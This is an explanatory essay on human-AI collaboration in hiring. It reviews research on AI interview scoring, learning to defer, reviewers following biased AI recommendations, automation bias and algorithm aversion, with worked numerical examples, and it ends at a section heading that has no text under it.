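Avery and colleagues tested the first half of this process. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool separately scored interviews from 1,019 applicants, and the researchers looked up applicants' careers on LinkedIn a year later. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting whether people had found a job and how senior it was. On shortlists based on the AI's scores, the share of women was also over ten percentage points higher, and the share of people from underrepresented racial minorities was over seven points higher.

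The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day and stayed close to the score they gave the first answer. Their scores also bunched together, which made it harder to tell which candidates were better. The AI's scores showed these patterns less or not at all.

This is strong evidence against assuming that people are better judges of interviews, but a career on LinkedIn depends on whom other employers hire, so it is not the same as good work for a particular employer. Most Fortune 100 companies use the tool, so some applicants may have found jobs partly because the same software scored them well elsewhere. That would make its predictions look more accurate than they are.

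Even if the AI is twice as good a judge, the recruiter's opinion may still be worth having. Suppose the AI's scores have a correlation of 0.30 with later job performance, the recruiter's scores have a correlation of 0.15, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.20 with each other. (These numbers are invented.) If both sets have the same spread, the correlation between their simple average and performance is

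(0.30 + 0.15) / √(2 × (1 + 0.20)) ≈ 0.29.

That is slightly worse than using the AI alone. Giving the AI's score three times the weight of the recruiter's raises the correlation to 0.31, which is slightly better. The benefit depends on the two judges making different mistakes. If the correlation between their scores were 0.50 instead of 0.20, the recruiter's score would add nothing to the AI's, so its best weight would be zero.

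Employers that use pass-or-fail verdicts also have to choose a rule for combining them. If the recruiter and the AI each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants, and their errors are independent, requiring both to approve loses 36% of the good applicants. Requiring only one approval loses 4%, but lets through more unsuitable people. Many employers require both approvals without meaning to, because their recruiters review only the applicants who pass an AI screen.

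Avery and colleagues compared the two sets of scores rather than hiring people on a combination of them. Breast-screening programmes in several European countries do combine two judgments, by having two radiologists read each mammogram and using a procedure to settle disagreements. Researchers have tested replacing one of the radiologists with an AI. Missed cancers often come to light later, so these programmes can learn which reader was right, whereas employers seldom find out which assessment of a rejected applicant was right.

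### The AI decides clear cases and defers the rest

In *deferral*, the AI makes some decisions alone and passes the other cases to a person. The simplest version passes along the cases the AI is least sure about. But a case that is hard for the AI may be just as hard for the reviewer, whose time is then wasted.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) proposed a method called *learning to defer*, which takes the human reviewer's abilities into account. The training data contain past cases, each with the correct answer and the reviewer's decision. During training, the system either answers a case itself or passes it to the reviewer, and it is penalized for errors either way. It therefore learns to answer the cases it handles better than the reviewer and pass on the rest.

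When all errors are equally serious, the AI should ideally defer whenever the reviewer is more likely than the AI to be right about a case. Training a system by counting its errors is difficult because a small adjustment to the model usually leaves the count unchanged. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) introduced a smoother measure of error that leads to the same rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

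An employer also has to consider how much time its reviewers have. Suppose the 1,000 applications fall into three groups, and the recruiter has ten hours, enough for 200 applications at three minutes each:

| Type of application | Number | AI's error rate | Recruiter's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CV | 700 | 5% | 10% |
| Career change or foreign qualification | 200 | 35% | 15% |
| CV with very little detail | 100 | 45% | 45% |

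If the AI decided all 1,000 cases alone, it would make 150 errors, an accuracy of 85%. A recruiter deciding them all alone would make 145 errors and need 50 hours. If the AI passed the recruiter the 200 applicants who are changing careers or have foreign qualifications and decided the rest, there would be 110 errors in total, an accuracy of 89%, and the recruiter would need ten hours.

Sending the recruiter the cases on which the AI is least sure would be less effective. The recruiter would spend five hours on the sparse CVs without improving the results and have time for only half of the middle group, leaving 130 errors. Spending five hours on the middle group alone would give the same result. For the sparse CVs, the employer would do better to ask the applicants for more information than to have a second judge guess.

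If the recruiter had even less time, the AI should defer cases to the recruiter, starting with the largest gap between *h* and *m*, until the hours ran out. If some cases took longer than others, it should rank them by errors avoided per minute. Both versions assume that the recruiter's error rates stay the same, but a recruiter who sees only difficult cases all day could tire or start to doubt every application.

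None of the work discussed here tests learning to defer in real hiring. Madras and colleagues used existing criminal-justice and health data and simulated the people who made the deferred decisions. Mozannar and Sontag used tasks including chest X-rays and offensive social media posts, again largely with simulated experts. The closest hiring study is *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026), which tested rules that require enough evidence and a stable result before an AI interviewer reaches a decision. It used synthetic answers instead of real applicants. AI also helped produce most of the reference judgements, mainly using the same family of models that had written the answers, so agreement with those judgements is weak evidence that the decisions were right.

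Even when the deferral rule works as intended, the recruiter never sees the errors the AI makes on standard CVs, 35 in the example. The danger is greater when all the unreviewed decisions have the same outcome.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants would do the job well, and the AI approves 100 people, 60 of whom are in that group. It has wrongly approved 40 people and wrongly rejected another 40. If its rejections are final and a recruiter checks only the approvals, even a perfect recruiter could remove the 40 unsuitable people but not recover the 40 good applicants who were rejected. The shortlist would still look excellent, because all 60 people left on it would do the job well.

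Suppose the AI's approvals are final and the recruiter checks only the rejections. The recruiter can reinstate the 40 good applicants the AI rejected, but the 40 unsuitable ones it approved go through unchecked. This does limited harm before an interview, where the employer has another chance to notice that an applicant is unsuitable. It is much riskier at the offer stage, where the next step is a job. This arrangement also benefits applicants who have learned what wording gets the AI's approval, since they can avoid human review.

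Applicants may also react better to an organisation when a human manager reviews the AI's rejections. Zhao and Wei describe two studies by Zhou and colleagues (2026) that found this, but the studies don't show that the reviewed decisions were more accurate or fairer.

An employer that uses deferral should therefore send uncertain approvals and uncertain rejections to a person, along with a random sample of the decisions the AI was sure about. In the last example, a random sample of 100 of the 900 rejections would take five hours to read and would include four or five good applicants on average. If the recruiter could recognise them, that would be enough to show the employer that its software was rejecting people worth interviewing.

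## When do reviewers follow recommendations they should reject?

A recruiter who reads a sample of rejected applications can rescue good applicants only by disagreeing with the software. In hiring experiments, people rarely disagreed with it when the candidates looked equally good. They spent less time on each application when they believed the AI was usually right than when they knew it often erred. But in the largest of these experiments, HR and banking professionals barely followed the AI, and they followed a discriminatory one as often as a fair one.

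Reviewers may need to reject a recommendation because it is wrong about a candidate or because the system behind it favours one group. They can spot a factual mistake in a single application, but bias is often visible only across many decisions.

### When the candidates look equally good

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people would correct an AI with racial preferences. Their 528 participants completed 1,526 usable screenings for 16 occupations, eight well paid (such as construction manager and nurse practitioner) and eight poorly paid (such as housekeeper and usher). In each screening, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés, then chose three people to interview.

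Two of the five candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the participant's group. Their names and their memberships in student and heritage organisations signalled their race. The fifth candidate had a résumé written for a different occupation, so anyone who chose him was probably not paying attention.

Each participant did the first screening without AI. In the other three, a green tick or red cross showed whether an AI supposedly recommended each candidate. The researchers had set these recommendations in advance:

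- Neutral advice favoured neither race.
- Moderately biased advice favoured one race about as strongly as three real language models did when the researchers had them rank similar résumés. Some participants saw the same degree of bias in the opposite direction.
- Severely biased advice ticked both candidates of one race and neither of the other.

Participants could split the three places between the races only two to one, unless they chose the unqualified candidate. The researchers therefore estimated how often White candidates got two of the three places. For the well-paid jobs, the results were:

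| AI's advice | Advice favouring White candidates | Screenings in which White candidates got two places |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

The pattern was similar for low-paid jobs. White candidates got two places in 41% of screenings without AI, in 85% when the AI severely favoured them, and in 14% when it severely favoured the other candidates.

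The 90% figure is easy to misread as White candidates' share of interview places. In 100 screenings there are 300 places. If White candidates get two places in 90 of the screenings and one in the other ten, they get 190 places, or 63%, compared with about half without AI. That is still a large shift, and the participants could hardly have followed the AI more closely, because it recommended only two people and they had to choose at least one whom it had rejected.

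The AI may have acted as a tie-breaker. The researchers wanted the four main candidates to be equally qualified, so they had 40 other people rate a larger set of work histories and picked the four with the most similar ratings for each job. A participant who can't tell four candidates apart loses nothing by choosing the two the AI recommended. Because these candidates were so similar and the AI never recommended the unqualified one, the experiment couldn't test whether people would accept a worse candidate because an AI recommended him.

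The tie-breaker explanation makes the participants look more sensible, but the outcome is still discriminatory. If an employer's software breaks every tie in favour of the same group, the other group loses out across hundreds of vacancies, even though each choice looks reasonable. The reviewer would also struggle to notice the bias, because each participant saw the severe bias only once, and even a system that picked two of the four candidates at random would pick two of the same race a third of the time. Close calls are common when a job attracts many similar applicants, so biased advice could influence many decisions without anyone approving a clearly bad one.

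The participants were US residents whom the researchers found through Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, and paid $8.65 for about 25 minutes. They were not professional recruiters, though about 39% said they had a little experience in hiring or managing people. Experience made no detectable difference to how participants responded to the AI, but this is a weak test of how full-time recruiters would behave.

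Participants also chose the unqualified candidate in 15% of the original 2,300 screenings. The researchers discarded these screenings and later removed another 429 because the AI's recommendations had appeared in the wrong proportions. Since the AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, the first exclusion removed some screenings in which people had ignored its advice. The remaining participants may therefore look more compliant than the full group was.

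Participants who thought little of the AI's advice also followed it. When the AI severely favoured non-White candidates for a well-paid job, participants who later called its advice poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates than they were without AI. Those who called the advice unimportant changed their choices by only four points when severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice bias more easily when it matches a familiar stereotype. This result was exploratory, but it fits an experiment they cite by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in which people relied less on an AI's recommendations when they noticed its bias.

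The experiment also tested a possible remedy, which was to have people take an implicit association test before the screenings rather than after. In this test, people sort words and faces as fast as they can, and the test measures whether they are quicker to pair one racial group with words such as "capable". Taking it first appeared to make stereotype-defying choices up to 13% more likely, but none of the separate comparisons behind this figure was statistically significant. The estimate also combines screenings with and without AI, so it doesn't show that the test helped people resist a biased system.

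### When people know that the AI discriminates

Unlike those participants, participants in a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre were told that the AI was biased. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). The centre later published the study as a longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025).

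The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they could measure, so they gave 528 members of the public two tasks. Participants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, which represented work. They also played a trust game, representing repayment to a bank, in which they received a loan, invested it at a profit and decided how much to give back.

The researchers then trained two kinds of AI model to predict who would be among the best 30%. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score based on a questionnaire. The "generic" models, which also used gender and nationality, strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

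Finally, each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. HR staff chose whom to hire for the adding task, and banking staff chose whom to lend to. About a third worked without AI, a third with the fair AI and a third with the generic AI. All the professionals earned more if the applicant they chose performed well.

Participants could see the generic AI's bias. The instructions warned that relying on it might lead to discrimination, and the screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, for example with two plus signs beside "Male" and two minus signs beside "Female".

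The warning made no detectable difference to how far people followed the AI. They gave the fair AI's grades no more weight than the generic AI's, but they gave little weight to either. Even when two applicants' overall grades were two steps apart, people chose the one with the better grade only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Professionals with an AI earned no more than those without one.

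Even a weak influence from AI can change who gets chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over otherwise similar men, and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against both women and Italians.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim. People ignored most of the advice from both the discriminatory AI and the fair one, though the headline finding, that they were "just as likely" to follow either, could suggest that they followed both closely. Their scepticism would have been useful if they had directed it at the discriminatory AI.

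Gaudeul and colleagues describe their result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. They also conclude that people overrode the fair AI in favour of applicants who matched their own preferences. However, people acted on those preferences to the same extent with the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI.

The payment scheme makes it hard to tell whether people who followed the discriminatory advice missed the warning or understood it and preferred the bonus. Following either AI every time would have earned most participants more than making their own choices, so anyone who rejected the generic AI on principle risked losing money. In the researchers' checks, the generic hiring model was right 91% of the time and the fair one 85%, although both figures may be too high because the researchers had no separate group of applicants to test the models on.

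If gender helps predict performance in an employer's data, a recommendation can be both accurate and discriminatory. A reviewer told only to pick the best performers has no reason to reject it.

Interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals suggest how reviewers see such conflicts. They regarded themselves as representatives of their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and put its interests first when these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. They were happy to let AI analyse data, less happy to let it guide a decision, and least willing to let it judge softer qualities. They also wanted guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never found out whether they or the AI had been right.

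Thirteen volunteers can't show how common these attitudes are, but the attitudes are a plausible reason why the warning had so little effect. A reviewer may assume that the employer chose the software, knows how it works and is content with the results.

People followed the AI to very different degrees in the two experiments on bias. For the well-paid jobs, severe bias shifted the choices of Wilson and colleagues' participants by about 40 percentage points, whereas the European professionals moved only a few points from an even split. The professionals knew about the bias, had relevant experience, and had written down their own preferences just before they chose. They also compared applicants who differed in education, income and interview score, which gave them other reasons to prefer one. This last factor probably matters most, because people who see no difference between candidates have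 little except the AI to go on. But the experiments differ in so many ways that this is only an informed guess.

### When the AI is usually right

Reviewers may have reason to reject a recommendation because it is biased or because it is simply wrong. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua builds a mathematical model of the idea that reviewers are tempted to stop checking when the advice is good, and tests it on professional recruiters.

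In the model, a candidate is either good or bad, and the machine gives the reviewer a score *s* between 0 and 1. Good candidates tend to get high scores and bad ones low scores. A number *a* measures the machine's precision. When *a* is 1, the score is useless, and as *a* grows, scores for good and bad candidates move further apart. If half of all candidates are good, the chance that a candidate with score *s* is good is

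*P* = *s*ᵃ⁻¹ / (*s*ᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹).

The reviewer gets 1 point for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. If *P* is the chance that a candidate is good, following the machine's score gives the reviewer a chance of being right equal to *P* or 1 − *P*, whichever is larger. The reviewer can instead find out the truth, but this takes time and effort equivalent to *C* points, leaving 1 − *C*. Checking is worthwhile only when *P* is between *C* and 1 − *C*. If *C* is 0.2, the reviewer checks candidates whose chance of being good is between 20% and 80% and follows the machine on the rest.

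The case of *a* = 2 is the simplest, because *P* then equals *s*. The reviewer checks everyone with a score between 0.2 and 0.8, which is 60% of candidates, and gets all of them right. They follow the machine on the other 40%, and it is wrong about one in ten of those. The pair therefore makes errors on 4% of all candidates. The same calculation for other levels of precision gives:

| Precision (*a*) | AI's accuracy alone | Candidates the reviewer checks | Pair's accuracy |
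|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 65% | 90% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 96.0% |
| 3 | 88% | 26% | 96.3% |
| 5 | 97% | 6% | 98.8% |

As the machine becomes more precise, the combined accuracy of the machine and reviewer first falls and then rises. The machine makes fewer mistakes, but the reviewer checks fewer of its decisions. At first, the lost checks lower accuracy more than the added precision raises it. Later, the machine is so accurate that the missing checks hardly matter.

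The reviewer behaves sensibly throughout. After subtracting the effort of checking, their average payoff rises steadily from 0.81 in the first row to 0.98 in the last. The conflict arises because the reviewer does the checking while the employer bears most of the harm from a bad decision. An employer that also pays for the reviewer's time might reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy in return for much less checking.

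In the model, whether the pair does better with a less accurate AI depends on how much effort checking takes (*C*). When *C* is 0.2, the pair would be right about 96% of the time whether the AI alone was 75% or 85% accurate. When *C* is 0.1, the pair would be right 99.0% of the time with the less accurate AI and 98.4% with the more accurate one. When *C* is 0.3, those figures would be 91.0% and 92.9%.

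Dell'Acqua also assumes that a reviewer who makes the effort always finds the right answer, so in his model the pair can never do worse than the AI alone. He did this to keep the mathematics simple, and he argues that the tension between quality and effort would remain without the assumption. But in hiring, if a careful recruiter is less accurate than the AI, getting the recruiter to check more can make decisions worse.

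### What the recruiters did

For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour, and offered a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter judged 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answer for each one.

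He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. The instructions described the AI's accuracy, but gave the perfect AI's as "more than 99%". Recruiters judged the first four applications alone and the next eight with their assigned AI, if they had one. After each of these 12, they learned whether they had been right. The remaining 32 applications counted towards the results, and recruiters received no feedback on them.

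Dell’Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. Adding his estimated effects to the averages of the group without AI gives these results:

| AI's accuracy | Time per application | Right decisions | Score on the ten-point measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 seconds | 72.3% | 7.08 |
| 75% | 30 seconds | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| 85% | 19 seconds | 74.4% | 7.16 |
| 100% | 19 seconds | 84.8% | 7.84 |

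The ten-point measure combines whether each decision was right with the recruiter's confidence, from 1 for wrong and extremely confident to 10 for right and extremely confident. Recruiters with the 75% AI scored higher than those with the 85% AI, at the edge of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06, or 0.05 with additional controls). The share of correct decisions differed by only one percentage point between the two groups, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). The recruiters with the worse AI may have had a better sense of when they were right without being right more often.

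The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, who took about as long as recruiters with no AI. So the gap exists because people slowed down when they knew their AI was unreliable, perhaps to compare its advice with the application. This is weaker evidence of "falling asleep" than the title suggests. The slower recruiters also did not open significantly more sections of each application.

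Kaya and Bogers summarised the result as experienced recruiters doing worse than inexperienced ones with higher-quality AI. The gap was largest with the perfect AI, which raised accuracy by 11 percentage points for experienced recruiters and 17 points for the others. Since that AI was never wrong, recruiters could lose accuracy only by overriding it, so the experienced recruiters' mistake was trusting their own judgement too much rather than failing to pay attention. With the 85% AI, the difference between the two groups was too small to interpret.

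### Were the recruiters too alert?

In *Human-AI collaboration*, Jason Collins (2024) draws the opposite lesson from the same experiment. By his reading, recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI were right about 74% of the time, so their interventions lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Those with the 75%-accurate AI did as well as the AI would have done alone. He concludes that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive.

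The rate at which recruiters followed the AI strengthens his case. Those with the 85% AI followed it on about 74% of applications and overrode it on the other 26%. Their own accuracy was also 74%, which by the override formula means that only about 30% of their overrides were right. For every 100 applications, the AI made 15 mistakes. The recruiters corrected about eight of these and accepted about seven, but they also overturned about 18 correct recommendations. They made more than twice as many errors by rejecting good advice as by following bad advice.

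This breakdown is rough. Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI reportedly followed it only 53% of the time. To reach 75% accuracy with so many overrides, they would have had to correct nearly all of its mistakes while rejecting almost as many correct recommendations. That would be strange for people who were right 72% of the time on their own, so the reported rate may not be a simple count of agreement. The overall comparison does not depend on that rate, because however often recruiters overrode the 85% accurate AI, their overrides did more harm than good.

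Collins also doubts that the difference between the 75% and 85% groups would appear again if someone repeated the experiment. The instructions differed in more than the percentage. They described one AI as performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes and the other as performing "well" with "some" mistakes, so the recruiters might have reacted to the words, the numbers or both. If the words were responsible, an employer could keep the better AI and describe it more modestly. Collins is more optimistic that the differences in time and effort would appear again in a repeat.

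Popular accounts have overstated the result. In the passage that Collins quotes, Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* states that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. In the working paper, they did slightly better, though not significantly. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a retrospective from the HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua works, calls the results "clear and striking" but still cites the 2022 working paper.

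Following Collins's advice to remove the recruiters is safe only if the employer knows that the AI is right 85% of the time and will stay that accurate. In the experiment, test scores showed how often the AI was right, but few real jobs depend on a single ability that someone has already measured. Real applicants also learn what the software rewards, and Dell'Acqua gives such gaming as one reason firms may want to keep a person involved.

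### How little the reviewers had to go on

These experiments provide little direct evidence of automation bias in hiring. Wilson and colleagues found that people agreed with an AI when they had no strong reason to disagree. The European professionals mostly decided for themselves. Only Dell'Acqua's experiment measured how much people checked, and his recruiters spent about as long on an application with a good AI as with none.

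All three experiments also put reviewers in a poor position to spot errors. Wilson and colleagues' participants had less than a minute per résumé. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had an hour for 44 applications, or about 80 seconds each, but typically used only 20 to 30 seconds. More time might not have made them more careful, because they chose not to use all the time they had. Gaudeul and colleagues mention no time limit, so we can't assume that haste explains their result.

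The lack of feedback was a more consistent problem. The first experiment gave people none, and the European professionals complained that they couldn't judge how well they or the AI had done. The freelance recruiters got feedback on only eight applications that came with AI advice. In eight cases, an AI that is 85% accurate makes about one mistake, and one that is 75% accurate makes about two. The recruiters might have roughly confirmed the advertised accuracy, but they could hardly have learned which kinds of candidate the AI misjudged.

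Reviewers also had almost no information of their own. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave the AI only details that the professionals could see. In the other two experiments, people worked from short constructed applications and couldn't phone a candidate, ask for a missing certificate or talk to a former employer. Reviewers could improve on the AI only by interpreting the same evidence better. These conditions resemble a recruiter's quick screening of hundreds of résumés, but not a manager's decision after an hour-long interview.

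None of the experiments had the AI recommend someone plainly unqualified and counted how many reviewers agreed, so they don't establish how reliably a person would catch that kind of mistake. Employers often keep a person in the process for that purpose. Wilson and colleagues' AI never recommended the unsuitable candidate, and the instructions to the freelance recruiters described the AI's mistakes as close calls. A reviewer who misses a subtle error in 20 seconds might still notice that an applicant for a nursing job has never worked as a nurse.

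## When do managers overrule recommendations they should follow?

The freelance recruiters who had an 85% accurate AI lost more by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice. Managers also seem to reject good advice in real hiring. Across 15 firms, those who most often overruled a job test's recommendations hired workers who left sooner. Laboratory experiments suggest this may be because people stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when their own mistakes are larger.

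### A job test at 15 firms

The field evidence comes from *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018), which studied firms hiring for the same low-skilled service job. The researchers could not name the job but liken it to data entry or call-centre work. The tool was a job test from before 2018, not a modern AI system. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire about their technical skills, personality, cognitive skills and responses to job scenarios. Based on which answers had gone with good performance in the past, the supplier's algorithm rated each applicant green (high potential, 48% of applicants), yellow (moderate, 32%) or red (low, 20%). HR managers saw the rating, and their firms encouraged them to use it, but they could hire whomever they preferred.

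The main outcome was how long workers stayed. Half of those who left did so within 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training, so early departures were expensive.

The firms introduced the test at different times in different places (131 locations, in an early version of the paper), so the researchers could compare hires made with and without it. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, which summarizes the early version, reports that people hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. In the 2017 revision, Hoffman and colleagues put the gain at just over 25%. The estimates seem to differ because of how they treat the 21% of workers who were still employed when the data ended. Counting only workers who had left gives a gain of 14% but omits many of those who stayed longest, whom the larger estimate takes into account.

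This gain counts as augmentation because it is the difference between managers who had the test and managers who didn't. No location hired on the colour alone, so the researchers needed another way to find out whether the managers' own judgement helped.

### What counted as an exception

A manager made an *exception* by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. Let *H* stand for the number hired of a given colour and *U* for the number left unhired. Then

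exceptions = *H*(yellow) × *U*(green) + *H*(red) × [*U*(green) + *U*(yellow)].

The exception rate is the number of exceptions divided by the largest number possible with the same applicants and vacancies, so it falls between 0 and 1. If ten green, six yellow and four red applicants compete for five jobs, a manager who hires three greens and two yellows has passed over seven greens for each yellow, which makes 2 × 7 = 14 exceptions. The most a manager could make is 70, by hiring all four reds and one yellow. The rate is 14/70, or 20%, close to the actual average of 22%.

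Managers who made exceptions more often hired people who left sooner. Compared with colleagues at the same location who had similar applicants, managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation (roughly ten percentage points) above average hired people who stayed about 6% less time. Locations with many exceptions also gained less from the test. The estimated gain in length of stay was about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, 9% at one a standard deviation above average, and 45% at one a standard deviation below.

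### From exceptions to bias or error

Hoffman and colleagues interpret this pattern with a simple model. A manager values each applicant at

(1 − *k*)*a* + *kb*,

where *a* is how good a worker the applicant would be for the firm and *b* is anything else that sways the manager, such as a shared hobby or a misleading impression from the interview. The number *k* measures how much *b* counts. The manager knows the colour and has some private information about *a*. If *k* is zero, the manager passes over a green applicant only when that private information outweighs the colour, so more exceptions should go with better hires. If *k* is large, the manager also makes exceptions because of *b*, and more exceptions can go with worse hires.

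Managers who made more exceptions ended up with worse hires. If the comparison between managers is fair, bias or error must explain a good part of the exceptions, though some may still have been right. Because *b* covers both prejudice and honest misjudgement, an employer can't tell from this result which of the two it has to fix.

The researchers also compared people hired as exceptions with better-graded applicants whom the same manager passed over and then hired in a later month. The passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired before them, and the passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than the reds. The difference between passed-over greens and the yellows hired before them was only 4% and could be chance. The comparison leaves out applicants who were passed over and never hired.

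A manager might knowingly choose someone who will leave early but work faster. The researchers checked this by comparing output per hour, such as the number of calls a worker handles, for 62,427 workers at six of the firms. Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who completed 0.11 fewer units an hour, against an average of 8.4. That difference could easily be chance, but the data rule out a benefit of more than about 0.08 units. The check covers only about a quarter of hires, and only those who finished training. The test's colour ratings barely predicted output either, so the test mostly predicted who would stay.

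None of this evidence comes from an experiment that randomly varied managers' freedom to make exceptions, so managers who make many exceptions may differ from their colleagues in other ways. The data also don't include job offers. If every green applicant turns down an offer and the manager then hires a yellow one, the hire counts as an exception even though the manager tried to follow the recommendation. This is less likely in applicant pools with at least as many greens as hires, and the result held in those pools. All of these managers had discretion, so even a perfectly fair comparison between them would not show what banning exceptions would do.

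### After people see an algorithm fail

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on why people reject forecasts that are better than their own. In three, participants played university admissions officers and used details such as test scores and interview quality to predict how well real business students had done. In the other two, they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. In four experiments, the researchers randomly assigned participants to first see the model's results, a human forecaster's results, both or neither. All participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or the person's would determine their bonus.

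Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's for the students and 90–97% more for the states. Yet in all four experiments, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Most had good reason to choose it, since 83% of participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better.

People reacted differently to the model's errors and their own. In the first experiment, confidence in the model was about 3.0 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.5 among those who had seen the model's. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly change people's confidence in themselves. Seeing the model perform sometimes had only a modest effect on whether people chose it. In the largest experiment, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 55% of those who had seen it perform chose it,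 compared with 63% of those who hadn't.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out that others often cite these experiments as evidence of how much people use algorithms in general, although the experiments test the effect of seeing an algorithm err. The three also report the opposite pattern, which they call "algorithm appreciation".

The job-test managers may have preferred their own impressions from the start. They may instead have lost trust in the test after hearing of green-rated hires who quit within weeks, but Hoffman and colleagues did not measure what managers had seen or how far they trusted the test. These managers also generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they may have seen few of the test's mistakes.

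### A little control

A second set of experiments, reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016; journal version 2018), tested whether people would use a model more often if they could change its forecasts. Participants predicted students' scores on a maths test, from 0 to 100, and were told that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 points on average. Among those who had to take the forecasts unchanged or not at all, only 32% chose the model. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each forecast by up to ten points, and 73% among those who could replace any ten of the 20 forecasts. Both of these groups were also more accurate than the people who could change nothing, because more of them used the model.

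People were more likely to choose the model when they could change its forecasts, but how much they could change them hardly mattered. In a second experiment, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, 71% when they could move them by up to ten points, and 68% when they could move them by only two. Few people moved the forecasts as far as they were allowed, and those with a ten-point limit changed them by five points on average.

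In an earlier draft, Dietvorst and colleagues also report an experiment with 1,040 people on the airline task. More people again chose the model when they could replace 10 of its 20 forecasts (77% against 47%), but this time the forecasts were no more accurate, partly because people made large changes.

That experiment may be the better guide to hiring, because a manager can only accept or reverse a rejection, not adjust it by two points. An employer could let managers adjust applicants' scores slightly, which would change the outcome only for applicants near the cut-off. Letting managers reverse decisions is more like letting people replace a model's forecasts, which made them more willing to use the model in both experiments but more accurate in only one.

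Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) retested whether letting people change an algorithm's output reduces their aversion to it, and also gave some of them control over how it worked. Choosing the training algorithm reduced aversion, but changing the factors it used did not. Control over both output and process worked no better than either kind alone. In seven experiments, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that consumers tend to avoid algorithmic advice because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms can't learn from their mistakes.

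Evidence from the LLM era is less consistent with a general dislike of algorithms. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people to judge whether answers to economics questions were correct. Some participants believed that human economists had written the answers, and others believed that AI chatbots had. Participants did not systematically favour the answers labelled as human. The experiment tested reactions to a label, but not how people act after a chatbot has given them a bad answer.

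### Both mistakes in one office

The same recruiter could follow an AI too readily in the morning and overrule it too readily in the afternoon, because the two tasks differ:

| | Rejecting applicants at the first cut | Choosing among finalists |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer knows | A résumé, read in seconds | An interview and a strong impression |
| What is at stake for the reviewer | Little, for any one applicant | A colleague they may have to work with |
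| Whether errors are visible | Almost never | Often, when a recommended hire fails |
| What time pressure encourages | Accepting the whole list | Hiring whoever is available now |
| More likely mistake | Overreliance | Underreliance |

Whether managers can see the software's errors may matter most. A manager who hires someone the software recommended sees the error if that person leaves after a month, but nobody finds out when the software wrongly rejects a good applicant. If people lose trust only after errors they see, managers will grow sceptical of the software's approvals while continuing to accept its rejections. This is an inference from separate experiments, and it might not hold where managers never learn how their hires turn out.

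Pressure to fill a vacancy can lead people either to overrule the software or to agree with it. According to NBER, the main duty of the job-test managers was to fill available slots. To them, an applicant rated yellow who can start on Monday may look better than one rated green who hasn't returned a call. But a recruiter with 900 applications to clear saves time by agreeing with the software.

### Should employers limit discretion?

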